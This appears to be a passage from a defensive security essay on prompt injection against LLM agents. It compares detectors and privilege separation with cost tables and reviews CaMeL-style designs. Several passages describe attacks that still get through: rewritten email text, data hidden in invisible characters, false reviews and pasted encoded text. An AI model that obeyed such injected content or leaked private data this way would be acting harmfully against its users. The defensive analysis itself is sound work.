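Separation can change which detectors are best, because misses no longer all cost the same:

expected loss = sum over channels of (injected items × miss rate × cost of a miss)

In the office-assistant example, the general guard misses 200 injected items a year and the four narrow detectors miss 110. If each miss causes a loss of 100 units, the yearly loss is 20,000 units with the general guard and 11,000 with the narrow detectors.

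Now suppose the builder separates the agent's privileges. The web reader can return only numbers and fixed choices, so a miss does 1 unit of harm. The email and document readers can also return names, dates and draft text, so a miss does 10 units. The coding part still has to read project files and run commands, so a miss there does 100. These harm values are invented, like the miss rates.

| Channel | Cost of a miss | Loss with the general guard | Loss with the narrow detectors |
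|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 1 | 100 | 25 |
| Email | 10 | 600 | 300 |
| Documents | 10 | 200 | 150 |
| Code | 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 2,900 | 4,475 |

The general guard now does better overall, even though it misses almost twice as many attacks as the narrow detectors. Most of the narrow detectors' advantage was on the web, where missed attacks now do little harm, and they are weakest on code, where missed attacks still do a lot. An attacker who can choose the channel would make this worse for the narrow detectors by sending more attacks through code.

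If the code detector missed 20% of attacks instead of 40%, the narrow detectors' total loss would fall to 2,475 and the ranking would reverse again. Their loss is lower than the general guard's whenever the code detector misses less than about 24% of attacks. The mixed design suggested earlier, in which the general guard screens only code, would also have a total loss of 2,475 and needs no new training.

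Reducing the code channel's privileges would also help. For bug reports, Jacob and colleagues suggest passing on only details such as the bug's type, file name and line number. If that reduced the loss from a miss in the code channel to 10, total losses would be 1,100 with the general guard and 875 with the original narrow detectors.

A builder who starts with the general guard and no separation saves 9,000 by switching to narrow detectors, but 17,100 by separating privileges. The larger saving is a reason to decide on the agent's privileges before choosing its detectors. Its size depends on how much separation lowers the cost of each miss.

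These totals leave out false alarms, which matter more once misses do less damage. Suppose the agent reads 600 harmless web pages a day. A web detector with a 1% false-positive rate would raise 2,190 false alarms a year, but after separation it prevents only 475 units of loss a year. If each false alarm causes one unit of loss, the detector does more harm than good unless its false-positive rate is below about 0.22%.

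The web reader therefore suits a narrow detector but may not justify spending much on one. A cheap detector with a strict threshold could be enough. On code, preventing one miss is worth 100 such false alarms, so the builder can set a much looser threshold there and justify the cost of collecting better training data.

### The guard's own privileges

One of the OpenSSH flaws was in code meant to detect an attack. The detector ran with full control of the machine, so the flaw let outsiders take over without logging in. After Provos and colleagues split the program into privileged and unprivileged parts, the detector ran without privileges.

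A general guard that reads an agent's every email, document and code file can create a similar risk, because it gathers in one place the private data that separation was meant to keep apart. Under Meta's rule, a guard that reads both untrusted input and private data shouldn't also be able to change things or communicate externally. The builder can isolate the guard like the parsers discussed earlier, and can also avoid keeping full copies of what it reads.

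A rented guard is harder to confine because the builder has to send private content to the supplier. Willison points out that CaMeL's quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. Many narrow detectors are even smaller, so they could run there too.

The guard's output can also expose the planner to the untrusted content it was separated from. If a guard reads a hostile email and explains its verdict to the planner in ordinary sentences, the attacker may be able to get an instruction into that explanation. A guard that has read untrusted content should therefore return only a verdict and a reason from a fixed list. Claude Code's action check can explain its refusals more safely because it doesn't read tool outputs.

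*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that refusals can also leak information in a CaMeL-style agent that handles private notes. An attacker who sees a refused request with its arguments can learn something about the notes, but showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

A builder can also split the guard itself into separate roles. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads the untrusted content and another decides the verdict. The benchmark's main comparison does not include this monitor, so it gives no evidence that the split makes a guard harder to fool.

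A general guard is safest when it can block actions but not grant permissions. In particular, untrusted content should stay untrusted even after the guard labels it "safe". If the email detector could approve raw emails for the planner to read, each missed injection would again cause a loss of 100, and the detector's 30 misses a year would cause a total loss of 3,000 instead of 300.

In Prudentia, only the user can vouch for untrusted content. Meta hopes oversight models will eventually provide some of the approvals its rule requires. That would save users time, but an injection that fooled the oversight model could again have its full effect.

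### Whether separation makes detectors unnecessary

Willison is sceptical of using AI to detect injection at all. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. He likes CaMeL because its protection comes from ordinary software. If separation works, a builder might reasonably ask why the agent needs detectors.

In the running example, separation without detectors would lose 14,500 units a year, five times as much as separation with the general guard. Code accounts for 10,000 of that and the web for only 500, so the case for detectors is strongest where separation has helped least.

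Separation also doesn't stop attackers from putting false content inside permitted values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another action, but it can rewrite the message. If the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the draft could contain private data encoded in invisible characters. A message to a colleague could contain a new injection aimed at that colleague's assistant.

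The impressive security results mostly exclude such attacks. When Costa and colleagues checked which attacks had succeeded, they didn't count those that only altered text without affecting the planner's actions or revealing private data. Jacob and colleagues report that no injections succeeded in their three case studies, but they exclude merely misleading content. A fake review that earns a product a score of ten out of ten would not count, even if it led the agent to buy the product.

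Detectors can catch only some of these attacks. An injection detector looks for instructions, so it can catch a review that tells the reader model to return a ten, but it has nothing to find in a review that only lies about the product, like the WAInjectBench caption with a false price. For important values, the builder needs either another source, such as the company's own order records, or a limit on what the agent may spend.

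*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that when a plan contains choices, an attacker who can't add a step may still be able to use false values to control which of the existing steps the agent takes. The system therefore restricts how the planner can call the quarantined model and adds redundancy to that model's work. The redundancy should help when an attack fools only one of the checks, but it can't help if they all rely on the same false content.

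An attacker can also trick the user. The quarantined model's summary might tell the user to copy a block of encoded text into a website, which would send private data to the attacker without using any of the agent's tools. Willison thinks an AI detector could be useful here, despite his general scepticism. It would only warn the user, so the builder could accept more false alarms.

Separation can still leak private information. Suppose an agent emails a stranger only when a private note mentions a merger. The stranger learns about the merger from receiving the email, even if the email contains nothing from the note. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that track data but not decisions don't protect every plan. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak in FIDES because preventing it would rule out too many useful tool calls.

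CaMeL also checks each tool call separately. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that cover a whole run, since CaMeL has no natural way to enforce requirements such as eventually notifying the user after a payment. An injection detector wouldn't catch a missing notification, because there may be no hostile text to detect.

When several agents work together, the separation has to extend to all of them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to a system in which one agent queries a database and another coordinates the work. Injected text reaches both agents through tool outputs, and CaMeL treats it as untrusted each time. If the coordinating agent trusted the database agent's answer, an injection in the database could reach a planner without passing through another detector.

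Builders will also be tempted to make exceptions, since strict separation blocks so many tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested a formally specified agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that some kinds of task required weaker defences. Its programming language makes the developer state each exception explicitly. A list of these exceptions would be useful for any separated agent, because it would show where a missed attack may still do serious harm and a better detector could be worthwhile.
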